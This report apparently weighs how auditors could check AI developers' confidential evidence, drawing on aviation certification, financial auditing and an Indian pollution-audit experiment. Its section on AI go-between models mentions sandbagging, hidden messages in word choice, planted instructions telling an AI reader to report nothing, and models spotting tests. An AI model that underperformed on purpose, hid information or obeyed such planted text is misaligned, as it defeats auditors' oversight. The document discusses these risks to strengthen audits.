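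A commitment stops a company from changing its records later, but not from lying when it first writes them. An enclave also cannot count chips that the company never declared. So the auditor still needs evidence from outside the logs, such as power measurements, purchase records or a visit to the data centre.

### Letting an AI read the secrets

Some questions need judgement instead of arithmetic. To check whether a model's risk report left out concerns raised by the staff who tested it, an auditor might have to read 100,000 internal messages, many of them about unreleased products. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI could summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly.

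An AI model could act as the go-between inside an enclave. The auditor and the company would agree on the model, the question and the length of the answer. The company would load its messages, the model would read them and write a short reply, and the enclave would delete everything else. Unlike a human auditor, the model would not retain the company's training methods when it was later used by a rival.

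The reply could still leak something. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) tests a system that runs language models on private inputs in an enclave, with a second model to monitor and paraphrase what they write. The second model comes from a different developer to make it less likely to favour the ones it supervises. Paraphrasing is a sensible precaution because a model could otherwise hide information in its choice of words. But it can blur an important finding, for example by changing "two engineers objected in writing" to "some staff had questions".

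If Anthropic's Claude examines Anthropic's messages, outsiders may suspect that its training has biased it in the company's favor. A rival's model would need either access to the rival's computers or to have its weights loaded into someone else's enclave. A model with public weights avoids both problems, though it may be less capable. A company could also cheat by planting instructions in its messages that tell any AI reading them to report nothing unusual.

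The model acting as go-between might also secretly underperform, and auditors can find this hard to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, auditors at first classified only one of five models correctly. Researchers had prepared those models for the experiment, so the result is weak evidence of how often an ordinary model would deliberately underperform when reading audit records.

For an auditor relying on a go-between, a careless summary that reports no objections would be worse than an open refusal. After a refusal, she knows that nobody has done the work. But she can't tell a careless summary from an accurate one, because the arrangement bars her from reading the messages herself.

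An auditor can measure a go-between model's reliability by planting problems for it to find. Suppose she writes 20 fake messages in which staff raise concerns, the company mixes them with the real messages, and the model reports 18 of the fakes along with 30 real concerns. It found 90% of the fakes, so there were probably about 30 / 0.9 ≈ 33 real concerns, of which it missed about three. If the fakes are more obvious than real complaints, or the model recognises them as a test, it will look more reliable than it is and the estimate of missed concerns will be too low.

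The auditor should also ask to read a few hundred of the real messages, chosen at random, in a guarded room on the company's premises. This exposes a small fraction of the company's secrets to one person and lets her check the model's summary against the messages. If she finds a serious objection that the model left out, she has good reason to doubt its summary of the rest.

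## How does aviation check designs that stay secret?

Aircraft makers have shown their designs to government inspectors for about a century, and their rivals still cannot read most of the files. These inspectors have much more leverage than AI auditors, because a frontier developer that refuses an audit can usually release its model anyway. An aircraft maker that refuses to show a record cannot sell its aircraft, since no airline can carry passengers in one that the regulator has not approved.

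### From drawings to a type certificate

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a design by issuing a *type certificate*. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. The maker applies and describes the aircraft. The FAA settles which published safety rules apply, and adds conditions for features that the rules did not foresee.
2. The maker and the FAA agree on how to show that the design meets each rule, for example by calculation, a laboratory test or a flight. The FAA calls this a *means of compliance*.
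3. The maker does the tests and submits its drawings, analyses and results.
4. FAA engineers, or people authorised to act for them, check the evidence, and FAA pilots fly the aircraft.
5. If the design meets every rule, the FAA issues the certificate.

Each new aircraft then needs its own *airworthiness certificate*, which confirms that the aircraft is safe to operate. If a danger emerges later, the FAA can order airlines to modify the aircraft or stop flying it.

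Test flights alone cannot show that an airliner is safe enough. Under FAA guidance, failures that would destroy the aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure, by the same arithmetic that limits tests of an AI model's behaviour. Manufacturers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. If each of two independent sensors fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours (10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰). An inspector has to see the design to check this calculation, because the sensors are not independent if they share a power supply.

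### Secret from rivals, open to the inspector

In 1935 the Fairchild company applied for a type certificate for a small aircraft, the F-45, and submitted its blueprints, engineering analyses and test reports. It built fewer than twenty. In 1997 Greg Herrick, who owned one of the last, asked the FAA for the files so that he could restore his plane. The FAA consulted Fairchild's corporate successor, which objected, and the FAA then refused the request because the files were trade secrets. Herrick sued and lost.

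Brent Taylor, whom Herrick had asked for help with the repairs, requested the same files and also sued. The lower courts threw out his case on the theory that Herrick had already represented him. In *Taylor v. Sturgell* (2008), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that theory, according to *Supreme Court rejects new limits on duplicative FOIA requests*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The Court did not decide whether the drawings were secret.

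Taylor finally won in *Taylor v. Babbitt* (2011), when the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that the design files were not trade secrets. An earlier owner of the design had let the government, in a 1955 letter, lend the files to people repairing their aircraft without requiring them to keep the contents confidential. The court also found that the 70-year-old technology had no commercial value to a company that no longer made aircraft.

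That reasoning does little to help anyone who wants to check a modern airliner. The passenger group FlyersRights requested the documents behind the FAA's decision to let Boeing's 737 MAX fly again after two crashes. The FAA found more than 100 and withheld or redacted most of them. The D.C. Circuit's *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc., and Paul Hudson v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2023) upheld the withholdings and redactions, although Boeing's chief executive had promised "the most open book the world has ever seen". An FAA order bars the agency from releasing a manufacturer's proprietary data without written permission.

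Boeing had developed its own methods for showing that the MAX met safety rules, and argued that even a table of contents would show rivals how it wins approval. The FAA also withheld two sets of its own comments because they would have revealed those methods. Outsiders could therefore read the rules and the FAA's decision, but not how Boeing had shown compliance. An AI audit would be similarly hard to check if its report gave the standard and the result but kept the tests secret.

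### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

When only the inspector can check the evidence, safety depends on how well the inspector understands it, and the FAA did not understand the 737 MAX well enough.

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The MAX's larger engines sat further forward and higher on the wings, which made the aircraft more likely to stall in certain conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this by pushing the nose down without a command from the pilots. It assured the FAA that MCAS would operate only in a high-speed wind-up turn, a tight manoeuvre that airline pilots rarely fly. The FAA accepted that existing 737 pilots could learn the new model in a few hours on a computer or tablet.

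Boeing then extended MCAS to operate at ordinary speeds. According to the D.C. Circuit, an employee who realised this wrote that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Boeing did not correct the record, and it reminded the FAA of an agreement to leave MCAS out of a report on pilot training. Pilots' manuals did not mention the system.

MCAS also relied on a single sensor at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, the software could push the nose down repeatedly. In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed that pilots would react to such a fault within about four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, reports that one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic.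 Boeing did not share this with the FAA.

On 29 October 2018, a MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157.

Some of the people who checked the MAX as FAA representatives were employed and paid by Boeing. The FAA has far fewer engineers than the industry it regulates, so it authorises companies to do some checks on its behalf, an arrangement called *delegation*. According to Business Jet Traveler's summary of the House report, one of these Boeing employees raised concerns about MCAS inside the company in 2016, including that it might activate repeatedly, but did not tell the FAA.

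The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found in 2021 that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, even though Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The House committee's staff took the crashes of a compliant aircraft as clear evidence that the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed.

One flaw was that the rules treated the MAX as a new version of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967, and gave too little guidance on adding new technology to an old design. The watchdog's recommendation to update the rule for changed products remains open. AI developers could repeat the mistake by reusing one model's safety case for its successor.

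The crashes are hard to blame on secrecy towards rivals, because Boeing kept information about MCAS from pilots, who were not competitors and might have noticed the danger. Even a well-informed inspector is therefore not enough, because users also need to know what a product can do without their command.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Aircraft makers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, including how the system can fail. The FAA must validate a maker's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the related safety checks. The FAA also approves the company engineers who act on its behalf, and the law forbids the company to interfere with their work.

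Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that during the MAX's recertification, Boeing had also inappropriately influenced the FAA's own simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. An AI company could similarly spoil a test by telling the auditor's volunteers what to expect.

### The door plug and the return of delegation

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without the four bolts that should have held it. Boeing had no record of the removal.

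The FAA had issued every MAX airworthiness certificate itself since 2019, so this aircraft had passed the agency's own final check, and delegation does not explain the accident. By the time of that check, the cabin wall hid the place where the bolts should have been. An AI auditor who sees only the finished model is in a similar position.

The FAA limited Boeing's production to 38 MAX aircraft a month and spent six weeks auditing the factories. It publicly reported only that it had found multiple failures to meet quality-control requirements. The New York Times obtained an FAA presentation showing that Boeing had failed 33 of 89 product audits and that Spirit AeroSystems, which built the fuselage, had failed 7 of 13. At Spirit, the auditors had watched mechanics check a door seal with a hotel key card. Publishing the number of failed audits would probably not have revealed any trade secrets.

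In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed one of the FAA's delegates to approve a MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time, even though the delegate had found that the plane did not meet the standards. The alleged violations occurred in 2023 and early 2024, after the reform law took effect.

Two weeks later, the FAA announced that it would let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, with the company and the agency alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). The FAA had taken over certificates for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. Its inspectors would use the time saved to watch critical stages of assembly, where they might notice faults such as missing bolts.

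On 20 July 2026, Boeing regained authority to issue airworthiness certificates for all its new MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA (2026) based the decision on eight months of data, which showed comparable findings in the weeks when Boeing issued the certificates and the weeks when the FAA did. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that the production limit had meanwhile risen to 47 a month. The FAA's decision covers only the final check of each aircraft and does not let Boeing approve its own designs.

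Having the FAA and Boeing alternate weeks is a clever way to test whether a company can be trusted to check itself, and AI auditors could adapt it by taking turns with a developer's own testers. But Boeing knew which weeks were its own and that the FAA was comparing results. The results would also match if both sides missed the same fault. Planting a few harmless faults and counting how many each side found would have been more informative, but the FAA's announcement doesn't mention such a test.

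### Accident reports, incident reports and airline audits

When a certified aircraft crashes, an agency other than the certifier investigates. In the United States, this is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA and can criticise it. The NTSB blamed the door-plug accident on Boeing's inadequate training and oversight of its workers, and also found the FAA's oversight ineffective. Manufacturers help with the technical work, but the NTSB writes the conclusions.

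US law lets the NTSB publish a trade secret to protect health and safety, after giving the owner a chance to comment. METR had no such power over the evidence Anthropic removed from its November assessment.

The Chicago Convention, an international treaty, requires other countries to investigate accidents and report on them, but many don't do it properly. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, found that only 63% of reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 met the treaty's requirements. The figure was 81% in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet states, and 19% in Africa. In November IATA's safety director said only about half of investigated accidents get a final report, according to Airways Magazine's *IATA Raises Concern Over Missing Accident Reports* (2026).

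Aviation also collects reports of mistakes that did not end in an accident. Since 1976, American pilots, mechanics and controllers have been able to send them to NASA, which removes the names before publishing the reports. The FAA generally won't fine or suspend someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days. NASA is a good choice to run the system because it does not regulate the people who report.

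A report is useful only if somebody acts on it. In November 2018, between the two crashes, a pilot told NASA that the MAX's flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient", but airlines kept flying the aircraft for another four months.

IATA adds a check with its Operational Safety Audit (IOSA), which examines how an airline operates, including how it trains crews and maintains aircraft. In 2025, airlines on the IOSA registry had 0.98 accidents per million flights, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. IATA runs the audit, so it has an interest in that comparison, and the two groups also differ in ways other than the audit.

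IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) says that unaudited airlines fly mainly turboprops, propeller aircraft that had 4.08 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 1.03 for jets. That cannot be true by number of flights, because IATA's rates and accident counts imply that unaudited airlines made about 8.2 million flights, while all the world's airlines made only 3.7 million turboprop flights. Still, if unaudited airlines had made all of those turboprop flights, their expected rate based on aircraft type alone would be about 2.4 accidents per million flights, close to the actual 2.55.

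Comparing the same type of aircraft gives a better idea of what else matters. IATA publishes these rates for its members, all of which are on the registry if the audit can cover them:

| Accidents per million flights, 2021–2025 average | IATA members | All airlines |
|---|---|---|
| Jets | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Turboprops | 1.16 | 3.70 |

Members do better with both types of aircraft, so aircraft type probably does not explain the whole difference, but the audit may not explain the rest. Members may also have more money, better airports and stricter national regulators, and rates in 2025 varied widely by region, from 0.16 in North Asia to 7.86 in Africa. An airline that expects to fail the audit also has little reason to apply. To isolate the audit's effect, researchers would have to follow similar airlines before and after they joined.

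Deaths are an even less reliable measure. IATA put the fatality risk for unaudited airlines at 0.00 per million flights in 2024 and 0.45 in 2025. Someone looking only at the 2024 figure might have concluded that the audit made flying more dangerous.

### What carries over to AI

Aviation shows that a company can open its designs to an inspector for decades without losing them to rivals. This is good evidence for audited secrecy, but weaker evidence that AI auditors would reach the right conclusions, because aviation inspectors have several kinds of help that AI auditors mostly lack.

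Aviation inspectors check secret evidence against detailed public rules that decades of accidents have shaped. Brundage and colleagues say that even the standards for how AI companies should work with outside assessors are at an early stage. An AI auditor therefore has to rely more on personal judgement or on rules the company wrote for itself.

Aircraft also change slowly. The FAA approved a fixed design for the MAX, and Boeing needed further approval to change it. By contrast, Brundage and colleagues warn that the conclusions of an AI audit may become misleading within days or weeks.

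The hardest difference to overcome may be that nobody can yet divide a large language model into parts with known failure rates, as engineers can with an aircraft. Its billions of weights do not correspond to separate components that an auditor could test and then combine in a calculation. The closest equivalent is to treat the safeguards around the model as parts. Two filters that each miss one dangerous request in a thousand would together miss one in a million if their failures were independent. But the same clever phrasing may get past both, just as one power failure can disable two sensors.

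Airlines made 38.7 million flights in 2025, and IATA has a detailed definition of an accident. There is no agreed count of AI uses or accidents, so a regulator cannot yet compare audited and unaudited developers even as roughly as IATA compares airlines.

An aviation regulator can ground an aircraft, while an AI auditor usually cannot stop a release. But the power to ground aircraft helps only when the regulator uses it. After the first MAX crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and grounded it only after the second crash.

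Embedded AI evaluators also lack the power to make a company stop. A METR evaluator at Anthropic works inside the company, much as the FAA's delegates do at Boeing, though Anthropic does not pay the evaluator's salary. But a delegate can refuse to sign a certificate, and Boeing cannot deliver the aircraft without it. When METR thought that Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold, its disagreement did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything.

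Confidential incident reporting would be easier to copy because it can work without settled standards or the power to take a product out of use. It does require a body that staff trust to remove their names from reports, and a promise from companies not to punish staff for reporting. An engineer who saw a model evade its monitors could describe what happened without revealing how the company had trained it.

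## How do financial auditors check confidential accounts, and how well?

Corporate finance may be a closer model for AI than aviation, because six AI companies have pledged to hire external auditors. A company that sells shares to the public shows its secrets to a private accounting firm that it pays, whereas aircraft makers show theirs to a government agency.

### What the auditor sees and what she publishes

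A large company's financial statements condense millions of private records into a few public tables. Investors can see total sales but not what each customer paid, which rivals would like to know. The auditor can read the contracts, invoices and board minutes behind the totals, and must keep them confidential.

Auditors don't have time to check every record, so they start by working out where the accounts are most likely to be wrong. They then test the company's *internal controls*, the routines that prevent or catch mistakes, such as a rule that the person who approves a payment cannot also send it. They also test the figures themselves, for example by counting boxes in a warehouse, asking customers to confirm what they owe, or finding out why profits doubled in a year when sales fell.

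The public gets a short opinion. In a clean opinion, the auditor states that the accounts are fair, in all material respects, under the accounting rules. If the accounts are wrong and the company refuses to correct them, she publishes an objection. If she cannot get enough evidence, she can decline to give an opinion. Her working papers stay private in every case.

### Materiality and assurance

A misstatement is *material* if it would probably change the judgement of a reasonable person relying on the accounts. Auditors often start with a threshold of about 5% of yearly profit before tax. For a company that earns $1 billion, that is $50 million, so an employee could steal $10 million without making a clean opinion wrong. But a small sum can also be material, such as a minor illegal payment that could lead to a large liability. This example comes from *AU Section 312*, a standard of the Public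 Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American public companies. The PCAOB replaced the standard in 2010.

The auditor has to look for material misstatements, whether they are unintentional errors, such as an extra zero, or deliberate fraud, such as an invented customer. Fraud is harder to find because somebody is hiding it. A small fraud by a manager usually matters more than a small error in one invoice, because it casts doubt on everything else the manager has told the auditor.

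A full audit gives *reasonable assurance*, which is high but not absolute. A cheaper check, called a review, gives only *limited assurance*. The reviewer mostly asks questions and compares figures, then reports that nothing has come to their attention suggesting the accounts are materially wrong. An AAL-1 finding of "no evidence" is similarly cautious, so a hospital that read it as a clean opinion would be trusting it too much.

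### The audit risk model

*Audit risk* is the risk that the accounts are materially wrong and the auditor fails to notice. PCAOB's *AS 1101*, the current standard, divides it into three parts:

- *Inherent risk* is how prone an item is to material misstatement before anyone considers the company's controls. It is higher for a complicated estimate than for a simple sum.
- *Control risk* is the risk that the company's controls will not prevent or catch the misstatement in time.
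- *Detection risk* is the risk that the auditor's own tests will miss it.

Auditors often write the relationship as a product:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose an auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%. She puts inherent risk at 0.8 and control risk at 0.5. Her detection risk can then be at most

0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125, or 12.5%

Out of 100 companies like this one, 40 would give the auditor accounts with a material misstatement. She could miss no more than five of those 40, a detection risk of 12.5%. If the company's controls caught no misstatements, control risk would be 1 and her detection risk could be no higher than 6.25%, so she would need to test about twice as rigorously.

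PCAOB's *AS 2315* divides detection risk further, between broad comparisons and detailed tests of individual records. If the comparisons would miss half of the misstatements that got past the controls, the detailed tests in this example could miss 25% of that half. The standard also explains how to test a control by sampling. An auditor who can tolerate a 5% failure rate might check 60 payments for the required approval. If all 60 have it, she can usually rely on the control, because a true failure rate of 5% would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. If two lack approval, she usually cannot, because that rate would produce two or fewer failures in about 42% of samples.

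The PCAOB warns that the model is not a complete formula. Multiplying the risks treats them as independent, but a dishonest chief executive can raise all three at once by inventing sales, overruling staff who object and giving the auditor forged contracts. *Summary of Conforming Amendments SSA 315 (Revised 2021)*, from Singapore's accountancy body ISCA, says that some control risk always remains because people can collude or managers can override the controls. It also lets auditors assess risk in words instead of percentages.

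Even a perfect check of a company's records cannot reveal something the company never recorded. An auditor looking for hidden debts therefore has to start with other evidence, such as payments the company made after the end of the year. Similarly, an AI auditor looking for an undeclared training run cannot rely on the company's job logs alone, because the run may be missing from them.

### Putting numbers on an AI audit

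An AI auditor could apply the audit risk model to a safety claim. Inherent risk would be the chance that the claim would be false if the company had no checks of its own. Control risk would be the chance that the company's checks missed a problem that made the claim false, and detection risk would be the chance that the auditor missed it too.

Experiments with planted flaws give a rough estimate of detection risk. The best tool that Sheshadri and colleagues tested succeeded 58% of the time, which implies a detection risk of 42% for similar flaws. A company could measure its control risk similarly, by planting flaws for its own testers. Inherent risk is much harder to estimate because nobody has a record of how often developers' safety claims turn out to be false. The auditor would have to guess, and lowering the guess from 0.8 to 0.1 would cut the calculated risk for the same audit by a factor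 of eight.

An audit risk of 5% would also be far too high for some claims. Suppose a developer says that its model cannot help build a biological weapon, and the public will accept only a 0.1% risk that the claim is false and the auditor misses it. With the same inherent and control risks as before, detection risk could be no higher than 0.25%. The auditor would have to catch 399 out of every 400 false claims, and no AI auditor has shown that it can come close. Estimating each term could still help people see which assumptions they disagree about, but publishing the final percentage would suggest more precision than anyone has.

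### Enron and Wirecard

Enron, an energy trading company, used partnerships run by its finance chief to hide debt and inflate its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had an office inside Enron's headquarters and knew about many of the arrangements. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept it as a client. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting experts, objected to Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from its work for the company.

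Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had shredded Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost almost all its business.

EY, the auditor of the German payments company Wirecard, failed in a more basic way. Wirecard claimed to have €1.9 billion in accounts managed by trustees in Asia, and EY gave it clean audit opinions for about a decade. In June 2020 two Philippine banks said documents showing the money were false. EY refused to sign the latest accounts, and Wirecard admitted the money probably did not exist. The Financial Times reported that for more than three years EY had not asked a Singapore bank directly about cash Wirecard said it held there, relying instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee.

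At Enron, Andersen had plenty of access but a strong financial reason not to object to what it found. At Wirecard, EY could have discovered the problem much earlier by writing to a bank. Paying auditors differently might help with conflicts of interest like Andersen's, but it would not ensure that auditors check the right things.

AI auditors could fail in either way. Andersen's office at Enron shows that working inside a company does not make an auditor independent of it. Wirecard shows the danger of relying on evidence that the company supplies, and METR relied heavily on such evidence when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1. An auditor checking a developer's computing power could ask the chip supplier, the cloud provider and the electricity company, just as EY could have asked the bank.

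### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

The American accounting profession largely policed itself before Enron's collapse. In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB to set auditing standards, inspect audit firms and punish misconduct. The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

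The Act also banned audit firms from selling many kinds of consulting, such as designing accounting systems, to the companies they audit. It put a committee of independent board members, instead of the company's managers, in charge of hiring the auditor. The partner in charge of an audit must hand it over after five years, but the company can keep the same firm and still pays for the audit.

Managers must now assess the company's internal controls every year, and at larger companies the auditor also gives their own opinion on them. This is called *attestation*. It can expose a weak control before anyone exploits it, so AI auditors have good reason to copy it. For example, an auditor could give an opinion on whether a developer's testing process would catch a dangerous model, even if every model so far had been safe.

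### How often audits fall short

The PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they audit more than 100 public companies, and at least once every three years if they audit fewer. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and read parts of the files. The most serious finding is a *Part I.A deficiency*, which means the firm signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it.

In 2025 the inspectors looked at 780 audits by 143 firms. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, gives the share with a Part I.A deficiency:

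| Audit firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| The Big Four in the US (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| The six largest US firms, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms with yearly inspections | 52% | 18% |
| Smaller US firms outside the global networks | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |

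A deficiency does not necessarily mean that the accounts were wrong. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) reports deficiencies in three of the 64 Deloitte audits that inspectors reviewed. In one, Deloitte had not tested any controls over the prices that a consumer goods company used to record some of its revenue. None of the three led to a corrected opinion. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, reports that only one of 312 reviewed audits led a company to restate its accounts.

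That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because the inspectors often cannot tell whether the accounts are wrong. They see the auditor's files and the company's public statements, but not the company's own books.

The rates also do not represent all audits, because inspectors mostly choose the ones they consider risky. They picked only 12 of the 64 Deloitte audits at random, and none of those had a Part I.A deficiency. With a sample that small, the deficiency rate across Deloitte's audits could still be as high as about 22%, at 95% confidence.

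### Better audits or gentler inspections

A falling deficiency rate can mean that auditors have improved or that inspectors have become more lenient. Leniency became harder to dismiss as an explanation after 2025, when the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and the Senate dropped the plan. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members. Ellis (2026) reports a 9% cut to the PCAOB's budget in *PCAOB finally publishes first audit inspection reports of Canadian accounting firms*.

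In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), former PCAOB lawyer George Kramer doubts the Big Four's results. He calculates that their deficiency rate would have been 14% to 17% if the earlier trend had continued, but it was 8%. EY's rate fell from 28% to 5% in a year, and he estimates that luck alone would produce such a drop 1 time in 6,000. The four reports were also dated up to nine weeks apart, although the previous year's all had the same date. Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings, but he acknowledges that this is speculation.

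His calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it assumes the audits were picked at random, and inspectors choose a different mix each year. His trend also starts in 2022. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* gives the Big Four's rate as 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021, so 8% is less unusual than it seems when compared only with the 26% of 2022 and 2023.

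Rates also fell sharply at smaller US firms, which counts against the idea that regulators favoured only the biggest ones. But the foreign members of the global networks did slightly worse, and audit regulators around the world also reported a small rise in inspected audits with findings, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. American auditors may have improved while others did not, or inspectors may have become more lenient with American firms. PCAOB chair Demetrios Logothetis told Jha that the board was still trying to identify the causes.

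Enforcement actions are a clearer sign that the regulator has become less aggressive. In 2025 the PCAOB completed 28 enforcement actions over audits before its previous chair left in July and five afterwards, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board PCAOB Enforcement Activity*. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that Logothetis, who became chair in February 2026, wants inspectors to use audit firms' internal assessments to identify risky audits. This could direct inspectors to the right files, but if a firm overlooks a risk in its own work, inspectors might miss it too.

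In August the PCAOB planned to close its office for investors' concerns (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In November, however, it created five new enforcement units, including one for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*).

The public cannot settle how well auditors check confidential accounts because the PCAOB's work is partly secret. The law keeps an audit firm's objections to a draft inspection report confidential. Published reports identify audited companies only by labels such as "Issuer A", so shareholders do not learn when a finding concerns their company. The PCAOB publishes its criticisms of a firm's quality controls only if the firm fails to fix the problems within 12 months. AI auditors could use a similar deadline for weaknesses in a developer's safeguards,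 since it would give the developer time to fix them and a reason to do so quickly.

Inspectors' secrets can leak as well. KPMG hired a former PCAOB employee in 2015 and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review. Its staff then went back and improved some of the files for those audits. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019.

### The expectation gap

A badly run company with honest accounts can receive a clean opinion, and so can one whose staff steal amounts too small to be material. Many people nevertheless assume that a clean opinion means the auditor has ruled out fraud and thinks the company is sound. Accountants call the difference between such beliefs and what auditors promise the *expectation gap*.

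Auditors sometimes blame their own failures on investors expecting too much of an audit. After Wirecard collapsed, EY said that even the most robust audit might not uncover a fraud in which many parties colluded. That is true of some frauds, but investors were right to expect EY to check with the bank. *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, from the SEC, states that auditors must obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of material misstatement, "whether caused by fraud or error". Clearer reports can correct misunderstandings about what an audit does, but they cannot make up for a test the auditor should have done.

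The gap could easily be wider for AI, because "independently audited" sounds like "safe". An audit might test only whether a model can help hackers, while a customer assumes it also covered medical advice and the company's security. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its scope, level of assurance and reasoning in a standard format. That would help, but financial auditors have explained the limits of their opinions for decades without closing the gap.

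### Using the financial model for AI

Financial audits show that companies can routinely let outsiders see their secrets without publishing them. The Big Four accounting firms audit companies that make up about 80% of US stock market value, so many competitors share an auditor. There have been leaks, such as in 2013, when a senior KPMG partner in Los Angeles admitted giving clients' unpublished results to a friend who traded on them. Companies still open their books, partly because the law requires it. An AI developer may have more to lose from a leak, since profit figures become public within weeks anyway, while a training method can stay valuable for much longer.

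Financial auditors also work with agreed accounting rules. Two auditors may disagree about what a building is worth, but they know which rule applies and what evidence it requires. AI auditors have no comparable rules, which helps explain why METR and Anthropic could disagree about the company's early-warning threshold.

Investors can sue an auditor whose careless work cost them money, so auditors have a reason to ask questions their clients would prefer to avoid. A nonprofit AI evaluator that publishes its findings as research probably risks little more than its reputation. Greater liability might make evaluators more careful, but it could also drive small ones out of business or make them unwilling to say anything definite.

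Unlike AI evaluators, financial auditors also have the power to withhold a clean opinion. The SEC generally will not accept a listed company's annual accounts if the auditor has rejected them or declined to give an opinion, and lenders and investors may pull out before the regulator acts. Wirecard filed for insolvency a week after EY refused to sign its accounts.

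## Who should choose, pay and supervise the auditor?

Wirecard paid EY's fees throughout the decade in which EY gave it clean opinions. Nearly every audit market works this way. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every audit market they knew of, the audited company directly hires its auditor. They created an exception for an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which is still the best evidence of what auditors do when they no longer depend on the companies they check.

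### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Under the original rules, the factory chose and paid the auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (then about $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

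In 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a trial covering 473 factories around the state's two largest cities. About half kept the old system. For the other half, which the researchers picked at random, four things changed:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor by lottery.
- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever it reported.
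- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The old system was nearly useless. In a sample of factories that had kept it, auditors reported that 93% met the limit for airborne particles, but when the engineers measured the same factories, 59% exceeded it. Of the auditors' figures, 73% fell just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the engineers' figures. Auditors seem to have been inventing numbers that would pass without looking too good.

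Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported that a factory met the limit in about 29% of readings. Under the new system, they did so in about 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from attracting better auditors.

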